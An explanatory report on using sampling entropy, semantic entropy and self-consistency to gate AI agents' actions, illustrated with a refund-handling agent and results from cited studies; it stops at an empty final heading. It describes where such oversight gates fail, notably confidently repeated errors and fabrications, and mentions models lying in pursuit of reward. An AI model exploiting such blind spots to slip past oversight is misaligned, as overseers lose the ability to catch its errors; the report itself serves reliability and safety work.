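# Can Sampling Entropy and Self-Consistency Reliably Gate the Actions of AI Agents?

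## What an action gate does and how its signal is judged

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The tools may search a database, run code, send a message or move money, so an agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation. One way to limit the damage is to make the agent pause when its output looks uncertain. A language model generates text by sampling from probabilities, and a developer can estimate uncertainty from those probabilities or from how much several samples disagree. How well this works depends on how well the estimates separate wrong actions from right ones.

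An agent might handle returns for an online shoe shop. A customer writes that the shoes arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The order contains two pairs, one at €60 and one at €140. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's refund policy and proposes a call to the payment tool to refund €140. A step is one move by the agent together with the result that comes back. A run is the complete attempt, from the customer's first message to the close of the case. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, because it involves judgment and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. But when Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service desk, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

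An action gate is a rule that checks a proposed action before the system carries it out, and allows it, asks for help or blocks it. In the shop example, the gate sits between the proposed refund and the payment tool. It can let the refund through, have the agent ask the customer which pair was damaged, hand the case to staff, or stop the run. The right response depends on who has the missing information. The customer knows which pair was damaged, but only staff can say whether the shop will make an exception to its policy. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between next-action ambiguity, where several next moves are plausible, and argument ambiguity, where an input to the action is unclear. The damaged shoes are a case of argument ambiguity because a refund is probably right but the amount is uncertain.

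Agents already pause on their own for reasons like these, whereas a gate makes them pause according to a rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified the pauses of the company's coding agent. In 35% of them the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting.

Many gates use no uncertainty signal. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes one that executes a call only if the tool is available, its preconditions hold, and every person or object mentioned in the request resolves to a known record. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to send high-risk actions, such as large refunds, to a person. These rules catch the problems their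 writers foresaw. An uncertainty signal might also flag the €140 refund because of something in that particular case that no rule covers.

### Sampling, temperature and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. For example, if a single token sets the refund amount and the model gives 0.7 to "140" and 0.3 to "60", about three in ten proposals will be for €60 when the step is repeated many times from the same point.

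Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature $T$, a token whose original probability is $p_i$ gets

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of the €140 refund rises from 0.70 to 0.84, at $T = 2$ it falls to 0.60, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In practice, repeated runs can still differ at temperature zero, even though they should be identical. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and attribute the remaining variation to sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing server load. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so anyone who gates such a model has to accept the provider's choice of spread.

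Shannon entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has 2.58 bits, since six equally likely faces are harder to guess than two. Now load the die so that it lands on six nine times in ten, with the other five faces sharing the rest equally. Its entropy drops to 0.70 bits, below that of the coin, although it still has six faces. The 0.7 to 0.3 split between the two refunds comes to 0.88 bits. At $T = 0.5$ the same split comes to 0.62 bits, with nothing about the shoes having changed, so entropies are comparable only at a fixed temperature.

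### Ranking errors and matching error rates

A gate uses a cut-off to turn a signal into a decision. For this to work, the signal has to rank wrong actions as more uncertain than right ones. If people read its values as probabilities, those values also have to match how often the agent is right.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding an equal amount to every confidence score does not change it (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

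Calibration is the match between confidence and the observed rate of being right. Of all the refunds that get a confidence of 0.8, eight in ten should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It sorts $N$ cases into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

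Zero is perfect. The value shifts with the number and width of the bins, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

A signal can meet either demand without meeting the other. Suppose three hypothetical signals score the same 100 proposed refunds, and the shop then checks the refunds by hand and finds 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Signal | Confidence given | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Passed at a cut-off of 0.9 | Wrong among those passed |
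|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80 for every refund | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | none passed |
| Inflated | 0.95 for the 80 right, 0.85 for the 20 wrong | 1.00 | 0.21 | 80 | 0 |
| Two-level | 0.96 for 50 refunds (48 right), 0.64 for the other 50 (32 right) | 0.75 | 0 | 50 | 2 |

The flat signal is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any constant predictor. The inflated signal separates every error from every correct refund, but a manager who took its numbers at face value and approved everything above 0.8 would approve all 20 errors.

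Coverage is the share of cases that the gate lets pass, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With no gate, the error rate is 20%. With the two-level signal and a cut-off of 0.9, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 4%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 raises coverage to 100% and selective risk to 20%. A low selective risk means little without its coverage, since a gate that passes only one easy refund in a hundred may well have a selective risk of zero.

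Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because a ranking does not tell a user how far to trust a given number. For a gate, ranking arguably matters more. If a signal ranks well, a developer can use past cases with known outcomes to set the cut-off where the errors begin (conformal methods do a version of this with a statistical guarantee), or to rescale the numbers until they match the observed accuracy. Rescaling that keeps the order cannot fix a poor ranking. Scores that combine calibration and ranking can mislead here. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. It is 0.134 for the two-level signal and 0.147 for the inflated one, although the inflated signal makes the better gate. All of this assumes that future refunds resemble the past cases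 the developer used.

In real agents too, calibration can improve without ranking improving. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents, after they had finished a task, how confident they were that they had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Ranking had generally improved on *τ-bench*, but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and files, where ranking was worse in some of the newest models than in their predecessors. Better calibration therefore does not establish whether a gate can use a model's confidence. Model developers publish little that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

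### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Every signal based on token probabilities or on self-consistency, the practice of sampling several answers and taking the most common one, has the same limit: a predictable answer can still be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate wrong answers that change with the random seed from those with a steady cause, such as misconceptions in the training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the steady kind strictly, as cases where the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and every further sample means the same thing. In this report, a varying error is one that changes or disappears on resampling, and a repeated error is one that all or nearly all samples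 share. If the damaged pair cost €60, the agent's proposal to refund €140 is a varying error, because three samples in ten would have exposed it. Suppose instead that the shop counts its 30-day return window from the date of purchase, but the agent always counts from delivery. The agent will then approve the same late refund in every sample, with entropy near zero, and no cut-off can separate that error from a correct refund with the same score. How far entropy and self-consistency can protect the shop therefore depends on which kind of error its agent mostly makes.

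### Why an action is harder to gate than an answer

Researchers developed most uncertainty signals on question answering, where a false alarm makes the reader check an answer again and a miss gives the reader a wrong answer. An agent's mistake can be harder to correct, since a refund may be impossible to recover once it has been sent. Anthropic had its model Claude classify about a million tool calls made through the company's public interface. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A good AUROC over all tool calls may therefore be weak evidence of how well a gate handles the 8,000 or so that appeared irreversible.

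The same chance of error can also call for different responses. Lin and colleagues use a measure called intervention advantage, which is the expected utility of stepping in at a given point minus the expected utility of carrying on. Suppose a refund has a 5% chance of being wrong, the shop cannot recover money sent in error, and a staff check costs €3 and catches every mistake. The expected loss without a check is €1 for a €20 refund and €7 for the €140 refund, so the check is worthwhile only for the larger one. The uncertainty signal could be identical in both cases, so the gate's decision should depend on the stakes as well as the signal.

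The gate has to decide before the outcome is known, using only what the agent has found out so far. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes reasons to hold back that are detectable before the first tool call from reasons that emerge only at runtime. If the customer hasn't said which pair arrived damaged, the agent can detect that at once, but it can discover an earlier refund on the same order only after the lookup. A single check at the start would miss that earlier refund, and the confidence an agent reports at the end of a run comes too late to stop a new one. Late outcomes also make gates hard to evaluate, because computing an AUROC for single steps requires someone to label those steps as right or wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 benchmarks for agents and multi-turn interaction and found that only four had annotations for every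 turn.

The environment adds uncertainty of its own. Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty of a run as the sum of a term for the task and opening request and, for each turn, a term for the agent's action and another for the response from the user or tool. Sampling the agent again from the same point measures only the action term. If the shop's database holds an outdated price for the shoes, every sample uses that price and proposes the same wrong refund, so the samples agree on an error that came from outside the model. Entropy can also be high when the model isn't wrong, for example when it could sensibly start by either reading the policy or looking up the order. Oh and colleagues see no way at present to tell this harmless variation from ignorance. When they used average token entropy to predict which customer-service runs would fail on τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, the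 AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 across two models and two kinds of task.

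## Entropy of the tokens in a single response

The average token entropy that predicted failed runs so poorly on τ²-bench is one of several ways to turn a response into a single uncertainty score. All of them use probabilities that the model computes anyway, so they need no further samples. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, given all the text before it. The Shannon entropy at that position, $h_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$, depends on the whole set of probabilities, whichever token the model goes on to write. Sequence log-probability uses only the tokens that the model did write, $y_1$ to $y_L$:

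$$\log_2 p(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log_2 p_t(y_t).$$

Every term is zero or negative, so the total falls as the response gets longer. Dividing by $L$ gives the length-normalised form, which is the average per token. Both serve as uncertainty scores when their signs are reversed. Token entropies also have to be combined, and a developer can take their mean, sum or maximum, or use only the tokens that matter.

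### A refund call, token by token

Suppose the shop's agent writes `refund(order='8841', amount=140)`, which splits into eleven tokens. The probabilities below are invented, with one alternative at each position.

| Token | Probability | Alternative | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.98 | ask the customer | 0.14 |
| `(` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |
| `order` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |
| `='` | 0.60 | `="` | 0.97 |
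| `884` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |
| `1` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |
| `',` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |
| `amount` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |
| `=` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |
| `140` | 0.70 | `60` | 0.88 |
| `)` | 0.999 | | 0.01 |

The amount has an entropy of 0.88 bits, but the mean over the call is only 0.19 because eight other tokens are nearly certain. The maximum avoids this averaging problem but comes from the opening quotation mark instead of the amount, and either choice of quotation mark is harmless. That choice also lowers the sequence probability, which is 0.41 for the exact string. The chance that the agent refunds €140 is about 0.68, since the version with double quotes would move the same money.

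Now suppose the amount has probability 0.999, but the agent adds the argument `reason='box crushed'`. This adds six tokens, of which four are nearly certain and two are words, each chosen from four equally likely options.

| Score (bits) | Amount in doubt | Amount settled, reason added |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 1.29 | 4.79 |
| The same, per token | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Mean entropy | 0.19 | 0.31 |
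| Maximum entropy | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Entropy at the amount | 0.88 | 0.01 |

All four whole-call scores rank the harmless call as more uncertain. The entropy at the amount argument ranks the calls correctly, but only because the developer knew in advance which argument to check. It also doesn't measure the uncertainty at the first token, where the agent had a small chance of asking the customer which pair was damaged.

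The whole-call scores fail because they add up uncertainty about format (the quotation mark), wording (the reason) and content (the amount). Real text shows the same mixture. *STRIDE* (2026), a study of how to train reasoning models, found that high-entropy tokens were often words of transition, checking or hesitation, and that those shared by correct and wrong solutions appeared about equally often in each. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that low-entropy tokens tend to be word endings, code and parts of formulas. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) found that in agents' runs, entropy tends to jump at the start of an action and fall as the model writes the rest. A mean over the call may therefore reflect uncertainty about which tool to use more than uncertainty about what to put in the call.

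### Tests on tool calls

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which gives a model a request and a list of functions and checks whether it writes the right call. The study used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and counted a call as correct if its parsed structure matched the reference. It computed the scores from the negative log-probabilities of the tokens written, not from entropies. With four kinds of answerable request pooled together, the sum of these values reached an AUROC of 0.76, the maximum 0.72 and the mean 0.71.

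Ye and colleagues also tried summing entropy over only the tokens that determine something about the call, such as which function to use, which arguments to include and what values to give them. These made up roughly half the tokens in one model's calls. The AUROC rose to 0.78, which was not a statistically significant gain, but calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091. The improvement was smaller than the refund example would suggest because nearly certain tokens add almost nothing to a sum, so dilution mainly affects the mean. Selecting tokens should matter more for tools that take free text, where the choice of wording adds more entropy.

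These scores have little uncertainty to measure in tool calls, where the average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. In one wrong call, the model added an argument, `year=1882`, that the correct answer did not contain. The token `year` was one of fewer than five at which the model was slightly uncertain. All ten further samples meant the same as the original call, so by resampling this was a repeated error. If an alternative has a probability of 3%, ten samples will all miss it about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}$), whereas a single set of token probabilities shows it. Whether an error counts as varying or repeated therefore depends partly on the number of samples, and token probabilities can hint at some errors that resampling would class as repeated.

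Gating on these scores reduced errors moderately. On requests that needed several calls and came with unnecessary functions, blocking the 30% of cases with the highest selected-token scores cut the error rate from 21% to 14%. Detection was slightly better when the mistake was making any call at all. The plain sum reached 0.81 on a mixture of simple requests and requests that the available function could not serve. All of these were single-turn tasks for small models, so we can infer little from them about a strong agent halfway through a refund case.

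### The Calibrated Entropy Score

If the mean loses the peak and the maximum can land on a quotation mark, combining them might help. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose the Calibrated Entropy Score, which does this by comparing a response with a reference set of correct answers. Let $\hat F_0(z)$ be the share of token entropies in the reference set that are no higher than $z$. For a new response with mean entropy $\bar h$ and maximum $h_{\max}$,

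$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

If the mean is at least as high as 64% of the reference entropies and the maximum is at least as high as all of them, the score is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 1} = 0.8$. An unlabelled version uses all past answers, right and wrong, as the reference.

The test covered ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, including trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Six of the models were open, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were from OpenAI, none newer than GPT-4.1. Each of the 80 pairings of model and benchmark supplied up to 500 answers, which a language model marked as right or wrong. The method's median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for plain mean entropy. Kernel language entropy, which draws ten samples and measures how far they differ in meaning, had medians of 0.647 to 0.651 across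 its variants. Another method that drew ten samples, and compared numerical representations of them, had the best median, 0.665. Methods that used one response therefore did about as well as those that used ten, though neither kind ranked the answers well.

Villani and colleagues built the reference set from the same answers on which they measured the AUROC. This probably matters less than it sounds, because $\hat F_0$ never decreases and so cannot change the order of the means or the order of the maxima. The median AUROC also stayed at 0.653 when they replaced half the reference set with tokens from wrong answers. Their choice of formula is a bigger worry. They compared 44 combinations of summary statistics on the same 80 pairings and found theirs the best, so its lead of 0.001 over the mean looks fragile.

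The paper also proves that the score's error rates shrink exponentially as responses get longer, provided that token entropies are independent and that wrong answers have a higher mean and a higher peak. In a simulation, error rates were around 30–40% at ten tokens, about the length of the refund call, and below 0.1% at 1,000. But the simulation built each answer by drawing token entropies independently from a pool taken from either right or wrong answers. Every simulated wrong answer therefore had a typical mix of token entropies, and none could be confidently wrong from start to finish. The paper concedes that no such test has any power when right and wrong answers have the same distribution of entropies, which is the most important case for a gate to catch.

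### Length as a rival explanation

Sequence log-probability falls with every extra token, so a score built on it could partly measure length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* how this can make a method look better than it is. Researchers often mark answers automatically by their word overlap with a reference answer, and some overlap measures penalise long answers even when they are correct. If the uncertainty score also penalises long answers, the two agree because of length rather than correctness. Random marking errors pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, but errors that correlate with the score can change which method ranks highest.

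Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models, grading the answers in seven ways. Under word overlap and similar measures, counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with the actual uncertainty methods. When language models graded the answers, counting ranked last. The language models' grades also agreed best with those of human annotators on a sample of 450 answers.

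Length does not account for the entropy results on tool calls, which are scored by matching their parsed structure, so brevity earns no credit. The number of tokens alone had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58 on the separate kinds of answerable request and 0.61 when Ye and colleagues pooled them. In the question-answering results of Villani and colleagues, length alone had a median AUROC of 0.562. Some of length's predictive value may be legitimate, since a request that needs three calls gives the agent three chances to make a mistake. Mean entropy, which removes the effect of length, did slightly worse on the pooled requests than on any single kind. Still, a gate that uses summed entropy will send more long calls to staff, including harmless ones with a wordy reason attached. A developer can check for this by testing a plain token count on the same past cases.

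Response length can provide most of the benefit of entropy when choosing which answers to check. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four open models 100 factual questions and 100 that had no answer, such as questions about invented diseases or people who never existed. Entropy separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.757, against 0.63 for response length. Mason and Anand then simulated a checker who could inspect 30% of the answers and replace any invented answer with an abstention. Accuracy rose from 75.8% with no checks to 87.6% with answers selected by length and 90.2% with answers selected by entropy, so length gave about four-fifths of the gain.

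### Confident inventions and honest refusals

Mason and Anand found that the references models invented had lower entropy than real ones, because a plausible surname and year are easy to write, while real references require specific details. A gate with an entropy cut-off would therefore have stopped the real references first. When Mason and Anand used a database lookup for citations and entropy for everything else, accuracy at the 30% budget rose slightly, to 91.8%.

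This result undercuts part of the paper's theory, which holds that under standard training a model cannot give high confidence to wrong tokens, because its confidence and its choice of token come from the same computation. In the invented citations, the model did give high confidence to wrong tokens. The shared computation ties entropy to how easily the model can predict a token, and a fluent invention can be very easy to predict. An agent may also invent an order number or a delivery address with low entropy, since it can fill in a familiar format without looking anything up. If so, checking the value against the shop's records is safer than relying on its entropy.

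Honest refusals also have low entropy, and Mason and Anand expect the signal to weaken as training teaches models to decline more often. This is a problem for tests that use entropy to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It matters less for an action gate, because an agent that declines to issue a refund has proposed nothing to block. Confident fabrications are the problem for the gate, because they have low entropy, as correct calls do.

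Reading a tool's output can also make an agent more certain without making it right. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) traced entropy in two open models as the models used tools to answer hard mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether or not the final answer was correct. Reading the outdated shoe price in the shop's database could likewise make an agent more certain of a wrong answer.

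### Which models expose the numbers

All of these scores require the provider to release token probabilities, and papers differ on how common that is. Mason and Anand write that early interfaces returned them, but that frontier and reasoning models typically return only text. Villani and colleagues, however, obtained the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1. Both accounts can be true because availability depends on the model and its settings. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, the settings that a model accepts can differ, particularly among newer reasoning models.

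Users of OpenAI's developer forum have tested which models return token probabilities and which let developers change the temperature. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user posted an error message refusing token probabilities for reasoning models, but still obtained some from GPT-5.1. A user reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only 1. According to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting when its reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-5.4 also supports temperature and token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, has listed both as unsupported for reasoning models in general. A developer who wants token probabilities may therefore have to give up the reasoning that makes the agent good at its job.

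Even a provider that returns token probabilities may not return them for actions. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a shared specification for model interfaces, lists an option to include them for the text of the assistant's messages but none for tool calls. The shop could then measure the entropy of the message to the customer about the refund, but not of the tool call that issues it. Without the probabilities, a developer can still run the step several times and compare the actions the agent proposes.

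## Semantic entropy, or disagreement in meaning between samples

If the shop's agent runs the same step ten times, the outputs will probably differ in wording even when they all amount to the same refund, so counting different strings would exaggerate the uncertainty. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping outputs by meaning and measuring how the samples spread across the groups. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar published an early version in 2023. The standard form comes from the 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues.

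### From ten samples to one number

Suppose the shop asks its agent to say in a sentence how much to refund for the damaged shoes. The developer samples ten answers from the same point, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1 and exclude the least likely tokens at each position. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and mark as right or wrong.

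The next step is to group the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "Refund €140 for the boots" entails "Refund €140", but the reverse fails because the shorter answer does not mention boots. The test takes the question into account because "€140" alone is not a statement and so cannot entail anything. Another language model checks for entailment, either a small one trained for the task or a general one prompted to do it.

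Comparing every answer with every other would take 45 comparisons for ten answers, but the algorithm rarely needs them all. It compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and opens a new group if none matches. Suppose six answers give €140, three give €60, and one says the customer must first explain which pair was damaged. If the algorithm processes them in that order, it needs 12 comparisons.

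Each group $C_i$ now needs a probability. The count-based version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of the $M$ samples that fall into the group:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{n_i}{M}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i).$$

Groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers have an entropy of $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.90$ nats. A nat is the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm and equals 1.44 bits. If all ten answers had been rewordings of "refund €140", they would have formed one group with probability 1, and the entropy would have been zero. Treating the ten strings as ten different outcomes would have given $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, the highest value possible with ten samples.

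The probability-weighted version uses the model's token probabilities as well. For a sampled answer $s$ with $L$ tokens, let $\tilde p(s)$ be its length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Then

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde p(s)}{\sum_{\text{all } s} \tilde p(s)},$$

and the entropy formula stays the same. Suppose the €140 answers have a normalised probability of 0.8 each, the €60 answers 0.6 each, and the request for more information 0.4. The groups add up to 4.8, 1.8 and 0.4. Dividing by their total of 7 gives 0.69, 0.26 and 0.06, and an entropy of 0.77 nats. The division is necessary because the sums can exceed 1, as they do here.

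The weighting makes little difference in practice. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, and Ye and colleagues got nearly identical AUROCs from them on tool calls. One likely reason is that probable answers already turn up more often among the samples, so weighting them partly counts the same information twice. A gate can therefore use counts alone, which is convenient because many providers return no token probabilities for actions. However, counting gives coarse scores. With ten samples, the lowest score above zero is 0.33 nats, for a split of nine to one. Cases where all ten samples agree all score zero, so a developer cannot set a cut-off that separates them.

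### The *Nature* experiments

The main experiment paired six open models with five sets of questions. The models were versions of LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge from Wikipedia, biomedicine, real Google searches and school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each set. The models answered in single sentences, and GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 pairings.

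| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the probability the model gives to its answer being true, after seeing its other samples and some marked examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | token probabilities of the samples, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether it will be right | 0.687 |

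Grouping samples by meaning accounts for the 0.10 gap between semantic entropy and naive entropy. The advantage was stable across model families and sizes, with semantic entropy scoring between 0.78 and 0.81, although P(True) seemed to improve in larger models. But in the later comparison by Villani and colleagues, methods that drew ten samples did little or no better than the mean token entropy of one response.

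Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to errors that vary between samples, which they call confabulations. In one of their examples, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one whose name differs by a single letter. In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, Farquhar warned that if a model makes consistent mistakes, "this new method won't catch that".

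The AUROC nevertheless covers every wrong answer, including those the model gives consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, and take it as evidence that confabulations make up a large part of all errors. That inference depends on their having withheld the passages that normally accompany some of the questions. They did so partly to induce confabulations, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. An agent usually has such material. The shop's agent has read the order and the policy before it proposes a refund, so a larger share of its remaining errors may come from misreading them in the same way every time.

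Longer outputs need extra steps, because two paragraphs can agree on one fact and disagree on another. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. Regenerating each sentence had worked poorly, because one sample might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The question-based score beat both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True), although P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once more than 20% of the claims had been rejected. Agents pose a similar problem to the changing topics of a biography, because the order of their steps can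 vary harmlessly.

### What a small sample misses

Ten samples give only an estimate of the true entropy, and the count-based estimate tends to be too low because rare meanings often don't appear in the sample. If an agent proposes €140 with a probability of 0.7 and €60 with a probability of 0.3, the true entropy is 0.61 nats. With two samples, the estimate is zero when they agree, which happens 58% of the time, and 0.69 when they differ, so it averages 0.29. With ten samples, it averages 0.56.

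The shortfall grows when there are many possible meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate that if a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples should miss at least one once there are more than four. They borrow a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey failed to find. If $f_1$ groups contain exactly one of the $n$ samples, the estimated coverage is $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$. This coverage is the estimated share of the model's answers whose meaning has already appeared, and has nothing to do with the share of cases a gate lets pass. The corrected entropy is

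$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C\hat p_i \ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$. The denominator is the chance that a meaning this common would appear at all, so rare groups get extra weight to make up for the ones that stayed hidden. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, coverage is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

McCabe and colleagues improved on this formula by adding a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on graded similarity between the answers. They tested it on five open models and four sets of questions, using the weighted entropy of 100 samples to approximate the true value. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate fell from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. The corrected entropy also detected wrong answers better than the usual versions, but two estimates of the number of meanings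 did better still. A gate may therefore work without the entropy if it has a good measure of how many different things the model might do.

None of this helps much when all ten samples agree. No group contains just one sample, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the entropy in the formula above stays at zero.

### The Bayesian estimator

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from a belief about how likely each meaning is and update it with every sample. Suppose there are $K$ possible meanings and $c_j$ of the $N$ samples have meaning $j$. With a Dirichlet prior, a standard starting belief for a set of probabilities, the expected entropy is

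$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(K\alpha + N + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Let $\alpha = 1$ and suppose the only options are refunds of €140 and €60. If two samples both say €140, the count-based entropy is zero but the Bayesian estimate is 0.46 nats, because two samples are weak evidence. After ten samples that all say €140, the estimate falls to 0.25.

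Token probabilities narrow the belief further, because a meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings combined. If the sampled wordings of "€140" have a total probability of 0.98, the other refund can have at most 0.02, and the entropy cannot exceed 0.10 nats. The estimator can therefore work with even a single sample, and can give different estimates for prompts whose samples all agree. Since the number of possible meanings is unknown, Ciosek and colleagues learn a distribution for it from 200 training prompts per dataset. They also keep drawing samples for a prompt until the estimate is certain enough.

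The test used three open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and four of the question sets from the *Nature* paper. On average, the estimator needed 41% fewer samples to match the AUROC of the original method. The benefit is largest with few samples. Averaged over the twelve pairings of model and dataset, AUROC with two samples was 0.75, against 0.68 for the count-based version, and with five samples it was 0.78 against 0.76. This reduction in samples is harder to obtain for an agent. Ciosek and colleagues describe the constraint from token probabilities as key to their results, and a provider may not return those probabilities for tool calls.

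The method's main limit is that even a perfect estimate of semantic entropy would let through an error that the agent repeats in every sample, such as the shop agent's approval of the late refund. Training on human preferences can make such agreement between samples more common. Semantic Energy, a later method, tries to score these cases using the values that the model computes before converting them into probabilities.

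### What the samples cost

In a blog post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues say that about five samples are plenty and that the method takes roughly ten times the compute of a plain answer, including the comparisons. Running the samples in parallel can save time. Ye and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to generate one call for each of 1,240 requests on eight models, and 3 hours to generate ten calls for each. Comparing the calls with an entailment model took hours more.

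A gate can limit the extra computation by sampling only before risky actions. In Anthropic's classification of tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Drawing ten extra samples before each of those would increase the number of generated calls by about 8%. The developer would have to know in advance which tools are risky, but OpenAI already advises developers to rate every tool's risk.

### Wrong groups

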